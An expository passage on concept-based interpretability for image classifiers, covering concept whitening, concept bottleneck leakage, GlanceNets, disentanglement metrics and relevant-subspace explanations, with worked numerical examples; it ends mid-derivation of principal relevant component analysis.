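The XNN's loss could not distinguish two clean features from their sum and difference, but labels can. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) changed the classifier itself, using example pictures of each concept to fix the axes of a hidden layer.

Concept whitening replaces a batch normalization layer, a standard component that shifts and rescales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1. The new module does this too, but it removes the correlations between units as well and then rotates the layer's axes towards the labelled concepts. Each axis is one entry of the new activation vector. The "airplane" axis should have high values for pictures of airplanes and low values for everything else.

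### Whitening, then rotating

Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the units. Whitening computes

$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Suppose two units each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, so they usually rise and fall together. Whitening moves a photograph at $(1, 1)$ relative to the mean to $(0.79, 0.79)$, and one at $(1, -1)$ to $(1.58, -1.58)$. Both photographs started equally far from the mean, but the one with the rarer combination is now twice as far from it as the other. After whitening, the whole dataset has variance 1 in every direction and the units have a correlation of 0.

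Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so whitening alone does not determine the axes. Chen and colleagues choose the rotation with labelled examples. If $m_j$ is the average of $\psi(z)$ over the example pictures of concept $j$, they look for the orthogonal matrix $Q$, with columns $q_1, q_2, \dots$, that solves

$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j^{\top} m_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^{\top}Q = I.$$

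The constraint keeps the axes perpendicular and of length 1. The module's output is $Q^{\top}\psi(z)$. In a convolutional layer, the module applies this transformation at every position in the image, which gives each axis a map of values. For each image, Chen and colleagues reduce each axis's map to one number by taking the maximum of each small patch and averaging the maxima.

Training mostly lowers the classification loss with $Q$ fixed. Once every 20 batches, it instead fixes everything else and rotates $Q$ towards the concept examples, using an update that keeps $Q$ exactly orthogonal. The concept labels are therefore used only to select among directions already present in the layer, and never directly train the earlier layers to recognise an airplane, for example. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the labels train the concept units.

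### Concepts that occur together

Whitening removes correlations between units, but it does not make the averages of two concepts perpendicular. Suppose the averages for "airplane" and "sky" both have length 1 after whitening and lie 60° apart. If the airplane axis points exactly at its average, the perpendicular sky axis misses its own average by 30°, and the objective is $\cos 0° + \cos 30° = 1.87$. The objective is highest, at $2\cos 15° = 1.93$, when each axis misses its average by 15°. The average airplane picture then scores 0.97 on the airplane axis and 0.26 on the sky axis. If the airplane average were twice as long, its axis would miss by 10° and the sky axis by 20°.

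Whether those 15° are a mistake depends on why the averages overlap. The network may have perpendicular directions for airplanes and sky, while the example pictures mix the two. Suppose the airplane examples average one part airplane to 0.27 parts sky, and the sky examples average the reverse. The averages are then 60° apart. Each axis, 15° from its average, points exactly at pure airplane or pure sky, so in this case the constraint corrects for the mixed examples.

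Concepts rarely co-occur so evenly, though. Most pictures of airplanes contain sky, but few pictures of sky contain an airplane. If the airplane examples average equal parts airplane and sky, and the sky examples are pure sky, the best perpendicular axes are each 27° from their concept's pure direction. Empty sky then scores 0.45 on the airplane axis, and an airplane in a hangar scores −0.45 on the sky axis. Without a label for sky, nothing would push the airplane axis away from sky, and empty sky would score 0.71 on it.

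Chen and colleagues say full decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as airplanes and sky. For future work, they suggest giving each general topic a group of axes that may correlate with one another but not with the axes of other topics. They cropped the example pictures to the object, which removed much of the background, but a photograph of a sunset still ranked higher on the airplane axis in deeper layers. They think this may be because the network uses sky to detect airplanes.

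### Purity, similarity and importance

Chen and colleagues measure the purity of an axis by its AUC, the probability that a random picture of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random picture of something else. If two airplane pictures score 3 and 1 and two other pictures score 2 and 0, the airplane picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An axis unrelated to the concept has an AUC of about 0.5.

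For similarity, they compute the average cosine $d_{pq}$ between the activation vectors of pictures of concept $p$ and pictures of concept $q$, and divide it by the similarity within each concept:

$$\frac{d_{pq}}{\sqrt{d_{pp}\,d_{qq}}}.$$

After every activation vector is scaled to length 1, this ratio equals the cosine of the angle between the two concepts' averages. The table shows the mean ratio for seven concepts in the classifier ResNet18 and the corresponding angle.

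| Network | Similarity ratio | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 20° |
| Standard, with an extra loss for classifying the concepts | 0.85 | 32° |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 | 70° |

The second row shows that training units to recognise concepts does little to separate the concepts. Whitening separates them far better, but 70° is still short of a right angle. If two equally strong concepts were 70° apart, each axis would be 10° off its concept. With seven such concepts, each axis would be about 20° off, because it has to be perpendicular to six others.

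The third measure, importance, is the classification loss after shuffling an axis's values among the test pictures, divided by the original loss. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.60, the importance is 1.2. A value of 1.0 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss. The airplane axis had a high importance for the class "airfield" and an importance near 1 for "bedroom". Importance describes a class over many pictures, whereas the XNN divides the logit of one photograph among concepts.

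### Scenes and skin lesions

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues took classifiers already trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, replaced one normalization layer in each, and trained them for one more pass over the data. The concepts came from MS COCO, a separate dataset with labelled boxes around 80 kinds of object. Each run used three concepts chosen at random.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
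|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% | −0.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% | −0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% | +0.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% | +0.2 |

The small gains in the last two rows may come from the extra training. The losses are also small, although these are averages over several choices of layer. In ResNet18, accuracy was lowest, at 53.5%, with the module in the 16th layer, where the concepts were generally purest. Going from three concepts to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Replacing the layer changed top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

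The AUC in the 16th layer was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed", compared with only 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69 in the second layer. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than concept activation vectors or the best single unit of an ordinary network.

The second layer is too early to represent an airplane, and the pictures with the highest values on its airplane axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. Pictures with high values on the bed axis tended to have warm colours. Chen and colleagues present these as simpler characteristics that the network learns on the way to the full concept. But which characteristics appear depends partly on how each map is reduced to a single number. With a plain average, pictures with high values on the second-layer "person" axis tended to have dense textures, while with the average of patch maxima they tended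 to have dark backgrounds with vertical lights.

In the skin-lesion study, networks classified lesions as benign or malignant, using a dataset of 9,058 images. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 71.65% for the standard network and 72.26% with concept whitening. The two concepts were "patient younger than 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across", chosen because the dataset already included this information. Age had an importance of about 1.0. Size was more important than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis, number 76, had no label. In the images that activated it most strongly, the response was highest along the lesion's border, and doctors regard an irregular border as a major warning sign of melanoma.

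### The axes without labels

Axis 76 was a useful discovery, but the study explained only two of the 512 axes, and the most important one was not among them. The alignment objective ignores the unlabelled axes, so it does not train each of them to represent a single concept.

Chen and colleagues partly address the labelling problem by drawing concepts from a separate dataset, so nobody has to label the classifier's own training pictures. Rudin and colleagues, who include two of the method's inventors, acknowledge that problems remain in their list of ten challenges for interpretable machine learning. Disentangling a layer of 500 units would require examples of 500 concepts, and loading them all would take a long time. Existing medical attributes may miss the concept that the network relies on, as the lesion study suggests. Concepts with continuous values, such as age, need an arbitrary cut-off.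 The module also covers only one layer, and the computation from there to the output often remains unexplained.

Their fifth challenge is therefore "complete" disentanglement, first of a whole layer and then of every layer at once. They state the goal for a concept $c$ and its unit as

$$\text{Signal}(c, \text{unit}) = \text{Signal}(c, \text{layer}),$$

meaning that everything the layer carries about the concept passes through that one unit. For the unlabelled axes, they suggest that an algorithm could propose concepts and a person could then judge whether each one makes sense.

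### Decorrelated is not independent

Even the labelled axes may not meet this goal. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is always its square, their correlation is 0, yet the first completely determines the second.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports a test of concept whitening on handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was less than 4, and its layer had axes for two concepts, with a third concept left out of training. The network passed all three original checks: lower correlation between axes, higher AUC and lower similarity between concepts. But a second model could predict any of the three concepts from any single axis with over 95% accuracy.

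Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this kind of test into a score. They train a small network to predict the label of concept $j$ from axis $i$ and record its AUC as $A_{ij}$. They then do the same from the true label of concept $i$, which gives $B_{ij}$. For $k$ concepts, the impurity is

$$\frac{2}{k}\,\lVert A-B\rVert_F .$$

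Suppose two concepts are independent, so that each label predicts itself perfectly and the other at chance:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.8\\0.7&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

The impurity is then 0.37, almost entirely because each axis carries information about the other concept. Subtracting $B$ accounts for concepts that occur together. If airplanes usually appear with sky, the airplane label already predicts sky to some extent, and the airplane axis can predict it equally well without adding to the impurity.

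On synthetic data, including pictures of simple shapes, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that had no concept labels. Concept bottleneck models were the purest. This comparison reduced each concept whitening axis to one number per picture. Keeping the axis's whole map, which can contain a picture's layout as well as a concept's strength, made concept whitening even less pure. These results are more worrying than the similarity ratios because the rest of the network can use any information in an axis, including information that the axis's name does not suggest.

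### From pictures to crystals

*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) applied concept whitening to networks that represent crystals as graphs of atoms. Accuracy in classifying how a crystal's layers stack was 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalization. Adding heavy noise to the concept values lowered accuracy to about 72% with whitening and 68% without.

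The three concepts for this task were the angles of a triangle of atoms, which always sum to 180°. If the angles have equal variance, each pair has a correlation of −0.5, and three uncorrelated axes can match them with an average correlation of at most 0.82, regardless of training.

In a second task, predicting magnetic order, the network reached 82.6% accuracy with nine physical concepts. Its best axes explained about 60% of the variance in electron counts and 40–50% of the variance in magnetic coupling strengths. These axes are related to their concepts but are not pure measures of them.

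### Separating directions after training

Other recent work leaves the classifier unchanged and separates the concept directions afterwards. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, trained concept activation vectors jointly, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2 .$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept directions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how well they fit the labels. Two directions 60° apart incur a penalty of 0.5. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method favours orthogonal directions, whereas concept whitening requires them.

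On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, the directions became almost perfectly orthogonal while their average AUC fell only slightly. AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". In an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" direction also produced moustaches and glasses, while adding the orthogonal one produced mainly the necktie.

Erogullari and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled test. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier learned to rely on it. A white box often appeared alongside the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations lowered accuracy on clean photographs, while subtracting the orthogonal direction made the classifier rely less on the timestamp and kept accuracy high.

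However, orthogonal directions guarantee uncorrelated codes only if the activations are white. For example, the two units with a correlation of 0.6 are perpendicular axes.

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) argue that concept whitening starts from the wrong directions, because the average airplane picture includes sky. They instead estimate the directions by regressing the activations on all concept labels at once. Pictures of sky without airplanes then show which part of the airplane average comes from sky. In the uneven example above, this would recover both pure directions.

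Zhou and Gerych tested 256 concepts, labelled by a language model, on top of a frozen network for images and text. They trained small added networks to reduce the overlap between concept directions, measured as the root mean square of their cosines. To test whether concepts combine cleanly, they added up each image's scores on ten concepts and checked whether the intended image ranked in the top five of 278.

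| Directions | Overlap | Intended image in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Averages, trained towards orthogonality | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Joint regression, then the nearest orthogonal set | 0 | 65.7% |
| Joint regression, trained towards orthogonality (ConceptBasis) | 0.057 | 72.8% |

The method in the fourth row makes the same compromise as the 15° split. It removes all the overlap between directions but leaves the activations unchanged. It achieves only about half of ConceptBasis's gain. The regression can only correct for concepts that have labels, so an unlabelled background can still influence a direction.

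The cleaner directions were worse at detecting their own concepts. On 174 concepts, the mean AUC was 0.907 for simple averages and 0.868 for ConceptBasis. Sky helps rank airplane pictures above the rest, so an airplane direction that includes some sky can have a higher AUC than one that does not. Chen and colleagues use AUC to measure purity, so a direction can score higher on purity partly because it mixes correlated concepts.

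## GlanceNets: concepts matched to the factors that generate the data

Comparing the concepts with whatever produced the pictures is a stricter test than ranking labelled pictures. In dSprites, a collection of small black-and-white images, a program drew each image from five settings: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. These settings are the generative factors of the data. In this stricter sense, concepts are disentangled if each concept variable corresponds to one factor, so that making the shape larger changes only one variable.

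Photographs come with no such list of settings, so researchers test the idea mostly on synthetic images and extend it to photographs by treating labelled attributes, such as hair colour, as the factors.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to recover the true factors just by fitting a model that generates images from a few variables.

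The simplest case has two factors, size $s$ and colour $c$, which are independent standard normal variables. Their normalized sum and difference are

$$u=\frac{s+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance 1 and their correlation is 0, so they too are independent standard normal variables. A model that starts from $u$ and $v$ can compute $s=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $c=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and then draw the same picture. The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of images can show which one is right. Raising the size by 1 changes both $u$ and $v$ by 0.71, so $u$ and $v$ are completely entangled if disentanglement means matching the factors.

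The theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density. If the factors are uniform, for example, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate the normal variables, and transform the results back into uniform ones. The XNN had the same problem when its loss could not distinguish "dots" and "red patch" from their sum and difference.

A method could still succeed in practice if its design happens to favour the right variables. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Settings and random starting points seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels. Labels distinguish $s$ and $c$ from $u$ and $v$ because a picture labelled with size 1 and colour 0 matches the values of $s$ and $c$, but not those of $u$ and $v$, which are both 0.71.

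### What leaks through a concept bottleneck

The concept bottleneck model uses labels most directly. If $g$ is the network that predicts the concepts and $f$ is the classifier that receives only those predictions, joint training with class label $y$ and concept labels $c$ minimises

$$\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_c\big(g(x),c\big).$$

A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. *Towards more holistic interpretability* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) measured 92.2% accuracy on concepts and 60.8% on species for a standard bottleneck model on the CUB bird photographs. Their own "disentangled" version reached 66.2% on species, but they use the word differently. They group hidden units that respond to the same images and separate the groups, but do not check whether a group matches one generative factor.

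Even accurate concepts can leak information that their names don't suggest. Suppose the variable for "red forehead" is 0.97 for goldfinches and 0.99 for woodpeckers. Both values correctly indicate a red forehead, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the loss, which requires each variable to predict its concept but does not restrict what else the variable encodes. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model raises the score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

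Leakage can also make a model less accurate when its concept predictions are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models with similar accuracy on dSprites, one with probabilities in the bottleneck and one with unrestricted scores. When they replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with the correct values, the model with probabilities improved, but the model with unrestricted scores, whose concepts were much less pure, became significantly less accurate. This is probably because correcting a leaky concept also overwrites the hidden information the classifier relies on.

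### Alignment with the factors

In *GlanceNets* (2022), Marconato, Passerini and Teso start from a definition of what makes concepts interpretable. They assume that people understand some of the generative factors, and they call the model's concept variables aligned with those factors if two conditions hold:

- Each factor has its own variable, and fixing the factor fixes that variable, whatever the other factors do.
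- The variable is a monotonic function of its factor, which means that it only rises or only falls as the factor increases.

A variable equal to twice the size plus 1 is aligned with size. A variable equal to size plus rotation fails the first condition. A variable equal to the distance between the size and its average passes the first condition but fails the second, because very small and very large shapes get the same value. Alignment is therefore stricter than disentanglement, although several variables may still represent the same factor.

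The GlanceNet itself is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. Its encoder turns an image into a normal distribution for each variable, and its decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn from those distributions. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the concept variables $z_J$, and the remaining variables serve only to rebuild the image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z)+\log p(y\mid z_J)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big)-\gamma\,\Omega(z,g).$$

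The two terms in the expectation reward accurate reconstruction and classification. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from a normal distribution assigned to the image's class. The centre of that normal distribution is the class's prototype. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises differences between the concept variables and the labelled factors $g$. These labels may come from a separate dataset and cover only some of the images.

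Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, on images of objects held by a robotic arm (MPI3D), and on celebrity photographs (CelebA). They varied the share of training images with factor labels from 1% to 100%. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 cases and had comparable accuracy in 14. The advantage in alignment reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. On these two datasets, labeling 1% of the images was enough for very high alignment.

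The celebrity photographs were harder. With labels for every image, the advantage was almost 8 points, but with labels for only 1% of images, both methods did poorly. The test used only the ten of 40 attributes that bottleneck models could learn well.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets use a separate mechanism to handle leakage, which Marconato and colleagues regard as a problem of unfamiliar data. Some factors stay fixed during training but vary later, and the learned concepts carry information about them. A GlanceNet therefore rejects an image if the decoder reconstructs it badly or if its latent variables lie too far from every class prototype. Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training images.

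In one test, the models learned concepts for the handwritten digits 4 and 5 from images of those digits alone. A classifier then used the two concept variables to predict whether other digits were odd or even, a task for which they should be useless. The leakage score is $2\,|\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12|$, so 64% accuracy counts as 28% leakage. In another test, the models trained on dSprites images with the shape almost always in the centre, and the classifier then predicted whether a shape was near one corner.

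| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

The improvement comes entirely from rejection, because without it GlanceNets leaked at least as much as the bottleneck model. GlanceNets rejected about 85% of the digits and nearly all the dSprites images. Each rejected image received a random label, which counts as no leakage, so a model that rejected everything would score perfectly. The concept variables still contain the extra information, even though refusing to classify a strange image is sensible. Rejection also can't prevent leakage on familiar images, such as when a "young" variable encodes a basketball team seen often in training.

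### Scoring the match to known factors

The alignment results rest on a measure called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a predictor for each of $K$ factors and record how important variable $i$ is for predicting factor $j$ as $R_{ij}$. They turn each variable's importances into shares and compute its disentanglement from their entropy:

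$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},\qquad D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

A variable that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With importances of 0.9 and 0.1 over two factors, the entropy is $0.9\times0.152+0.1\times3.322=0.47$, so the score is only 0.53. If there were ten factors and the other eight had an importance of 0, the same variable would score 0.86, because the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. Scores from datasets with different numbers of factors are therefore hard to compare.

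The overall score weights each variable by its total importance, so unused variables hardly count. Completeness is calculated the same way, but from one factor's importances across all variables. It is highest when only one variable is important for predicting the factor. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors.

The disentanglement score also depends on the choice of predictor. On images of a teapot, a variational autoencoder with a stronger KL penalty scored 0.66 with linear predictors and 0.90 with random forests. A competing model, InfoGAN, scored 0.75 and 0.91, so its lead was 0.09 with linear predictors but only 0.01 with random forests. Marconato and colleagues used linear predictors because alignment requires a simple relation between variable and factor.

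The mutual information gap asks whether one variable knows much more about a factor than any other does. For factor $k$, with entropy $H(g_k)$, it is

$$\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};g_k)-I(z_{\text{second}};g_k)}{H(g_k)},$$

averaged over all factors. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the variable reduces uncertainty about the factor. If a factor has an entropy of 1 bit and the two best variables provide 0.8 and 0.3 bits about it, the gap is 0.5. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found that the various measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

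### Impurities that DCI misses

DCI and the mutual information gap can both miss leakage, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed with an artificial example. They generated five binary concepts and a pure code for each, drawn at random from 0.95 to 1 if the concept was present and from 0 to 0.05 if it was absent. They then made an impure version by dividing each range into 16 small intervals, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so that a single variable revealed all five.

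| Score | Pure code | Impure code |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |

The mutual information gap probably didn't reflect the difference because it is usually computed by sorting a variable's values into bins. With 20 bins between 0 and 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, so all 16 intervals fall into the same bin.

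The oracle impurity score, which revealed the impurity in concept whitening, measures how much information a single variable contains about other concepts. The niche impurity score measures information spread over several variables. For each concept, it excludes the variables whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, uses the remaining ones to predict the concept, and averages the AUC over concepts and thresholds. A score of 50% means that the remaining variables contain no information about the concept. The pure code scored 66% mainly because the five concepts were correlated and the niche score, unlike the oracle score, does not subtract the information that the true labels already carry about one another.

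Both scores compare predictions with labels, so they can't detect when a model predicts a concept from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models that relied on irrelevant regions even though both scores indicated no impurity. Detecting this required changing parts of the image and observing the effect on the concept predictions.

### When factors occur together

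Correlated factors can make a good model score poorly on the mutual information gap, as *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) points out. Suppose two binary factors are each present in half the images and agree in 90% of them. Each factor then provides 0.53 bits about the other. A perfect model has one variable for each factor. The first factor's variable provides 1 bit about that factor, but the second factor's variable also provides 0.53 bits about it, so the gap is only 0.47. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found that several other measures also failed to reach their maximum on correlated factors, while DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores barely changed.

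Correlations also make the models themselves worse, and an overall score may not show this. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated two factors. Most disentanglement methods assume that the variables are independent. If large objects appear only at certain viewing angles, a perfectly disentangled model that makes this assumption would also generate them at other angles. It would therefore fit the data worse than an entangled model, so training discourages disentanglement.

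The models tended to mix the two factors. One variable typically followed the joint trend of size and angle, and another followed deviations from it. Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors. With the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.38, while the median for other pairs was 0.09. A score averaged over all factors did not reveal the one bad pair. Correcting the two variables with just 100 labelled images lowered the pair's score to 0.17.

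One way to correct the measures is to train on correlated data but compute the scores on data where every combination of factors occurs equally often, as *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) does. This works for synthetic images, but no set of celebrity photographs has every combination of attributes. GlanceNets' alignment scores are therefore harder to interpret on CelebA than on dSprites.

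### Concepts made of several factors

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, object to matching concepts and factors one to one. "Black hair" and "black beard" share a colour, and "black hair" and "wavy hair" both involve hair. If each concept is its own factor, the model can't represent what the concepts have in common.

CoLiDR therefore learns factors without labels and builds the labelled concepts from them. A variational autoencoder produces 64 factor variables for synthetic images or 512 for photographs. A small network transforms each variable separately, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results. A penalty keeps most of the transformed values small, so only the important factors contribute. Another part of the model recovers the factors from the concepts, and training penalises the squared difference between the original and recovered values.

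| Class accuracy | dSprites | Shapes3D | CelebA | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 92.4% | 91.3% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| GlanceNet, without rejection | 93.1% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 51.7% |
| CoLiDR | 92.9% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

These differences are too small to favour any of the three. The heatmaps differ more. For simple concepts in CelebA, the heatmaps of CoLiDR's two most important factor variables had an intersection over union of 0.74 with the reference regions, compared with 0.31 for the bottleneck model. So CoLiDR's factors seem to respond to the right part of the face.

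It is less clear that the factors CoLiDR learns are the true ones. It learns them without factor labels, so the impossibility result applies, and the concept labels constrain only combinations of factors. Sinha and colleagues also assume that the factor variables are independent. Locatello and colleagues found that even when methods of this kind remove correlations between the encoder's randomly sampled values, they often leave correlations between its average values, which people normally use as the representation.

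### Newer tests for leakage

Recent work measures leakage more directly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ provide about the class beyond what the true concepts provide:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

If the true concepts leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the class, and adding the predicted concepts reduces this to 0.2 bits, the leakage is 0.3 bits.

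*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple test for leakage that doesn't require estimating information. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels reveal nothing about an image or its class, and retrain the model. Any ability to predict the class must then come from leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a competing model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its classifier used class information in the continuous concept values.

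But low leakage doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four models, measured as how much more information about the class their predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic one 0.108. The ECBM model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts wouldn't improve its predictions.

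Eliminating leakage can also make predictions worse if the labelled concepts do not fully determine the class. Some models let the missing information bypass the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage but notes that removing them can substantially reduce accuracy.

### When data can reveal the concepts

The impossibility result leaves open which further assumptions would make hidden concepts recoverable. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that they can be recovered if the classes differ enough in the concepts they involve, without assuming any particular kind of concept or model. The proof starts from pairs of classes and separates what is unique to each from the rest. Class labels, which every classifier's training data has, can thus partly replace concept labels.

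*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests how well known concepts, such as sentiment, can be recovered from language models as the concepts become more correlated in the training data. No method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without extra assumptions. For sparse autoencoders, training on a large body of ordinary text worked about as well as training on data chosen for the concepts.

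Even a successful proof of recovery may not identify one true set of concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) interprets such proofs as describing all the sets of concepts that fit the available data and assumptions equally well. In the example of size and colour, unlabelled images leave every rotation of the two factors possible. Labelling the images with both factors rules out the rotations, but it does so by adopting size and colour as the terms people want to use to describe the picture.

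## Relevant subspaces: splitting one explanation into several parts

We can choose among the possible rotations of a layer by using labels, or by looking at how the network responds to the activations and preferring the directions its decision depends on. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach for trained classifiers, without concept labels or retraining. The method divides a hidden layer into a few perpendicular subspaces, each containing one or more directions, and computes a separate heatmap for each subspace. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, the heatmaps for four subspaces highlighted the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

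Principal component analysis (PCA) also needs no labels, but it picks the directions along which activations vary most, and some of these may not affect the network's decision. For example, a layer's activations might vary strongly with the colour of the sky even though the network recognises flickers by their plumage. Chormai and colleagues therefore maximise relevance, the part of the logit that an attribution method assigns to a direction or subspace.

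### A rotation that leaves the network unchanged

Let $a$ be the activation vector and $U = (U_1 | \dots | U_K)$ an orthogonal matrix whose columns form $K$ blocks, one for each subspace. Chormai and colleagues insert a "virtual layer" that computes

$$h_k = U_k^{\top}a, \qquad a' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k h_k = a.$$

The vector $h_k$ contains the coordinates of $a$ in subspace $k$. The second step exactly undoes the first, so the network's outputs don't change. The XNN, by contrast, only approximates the logit, and concept whitening changes the classifier.

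To find out how much each subspace matters, one first runs an attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which assigns a relevance $R_j$ to each unit. The context vector $c$ has the entries $c_j = R_j/a_j$ for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so it measures relevance per unit of activation. If the attribution method multiplies the gradient by the activation, $c$ is simply the gradient of the logit. For Integrated Gradients, it is the gradient averaged along the path from the baseline. The relevance of subspace $k$ is then

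$$R_k = (U_k^{\top}a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}c).$$

Suppose $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, as in a network whose logit is twice the second unit. The units have relevances of 0 and 2. Rotating the axes by 45°, to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, changes the coordinates of $a$ to 2.83 and 1.41 and those of $c$ to 1.41 and −1.41. The relevances are now 4 and −2, which still sum to 2.

The total is always the same, because

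$$\sum_k R_k = a^{\top}\Big(\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}\Big)c = a^{\top}c = \sum_j R_j.$$

This property, called conservation, holds for random axes too. A negative part need not be evidence against the class. In the flicker example, the −2 comes entirely from the choice of axes. Negative parts are impossible in every basis only if $c$ is a non-negative multiple of $a$. In that case, $R_k$ is that multiple times the squared length of $U_k^{\top}a$, which cannot be negative.

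A second attribution step traces each $R_k$ back to the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues did the same for single units, and the virtual layer extends it to any set of perpendicular directions. With LRP, the heatmaps of the subspaces normally add up to the ordinary heatmap at every pixel. The approximations that Chormai and colleagues use for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values preserve only the overall total.

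### The most relevant direction

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the $d$ perpendicular directions that together carry the most relevance, averaged over many activation vectors of one class. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the average relevance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}a)(u^{\top}c)\big] = \tfrac12\,u^{\top}\Sigma u, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[ac^{\top}+ca^{\top}\big].$$

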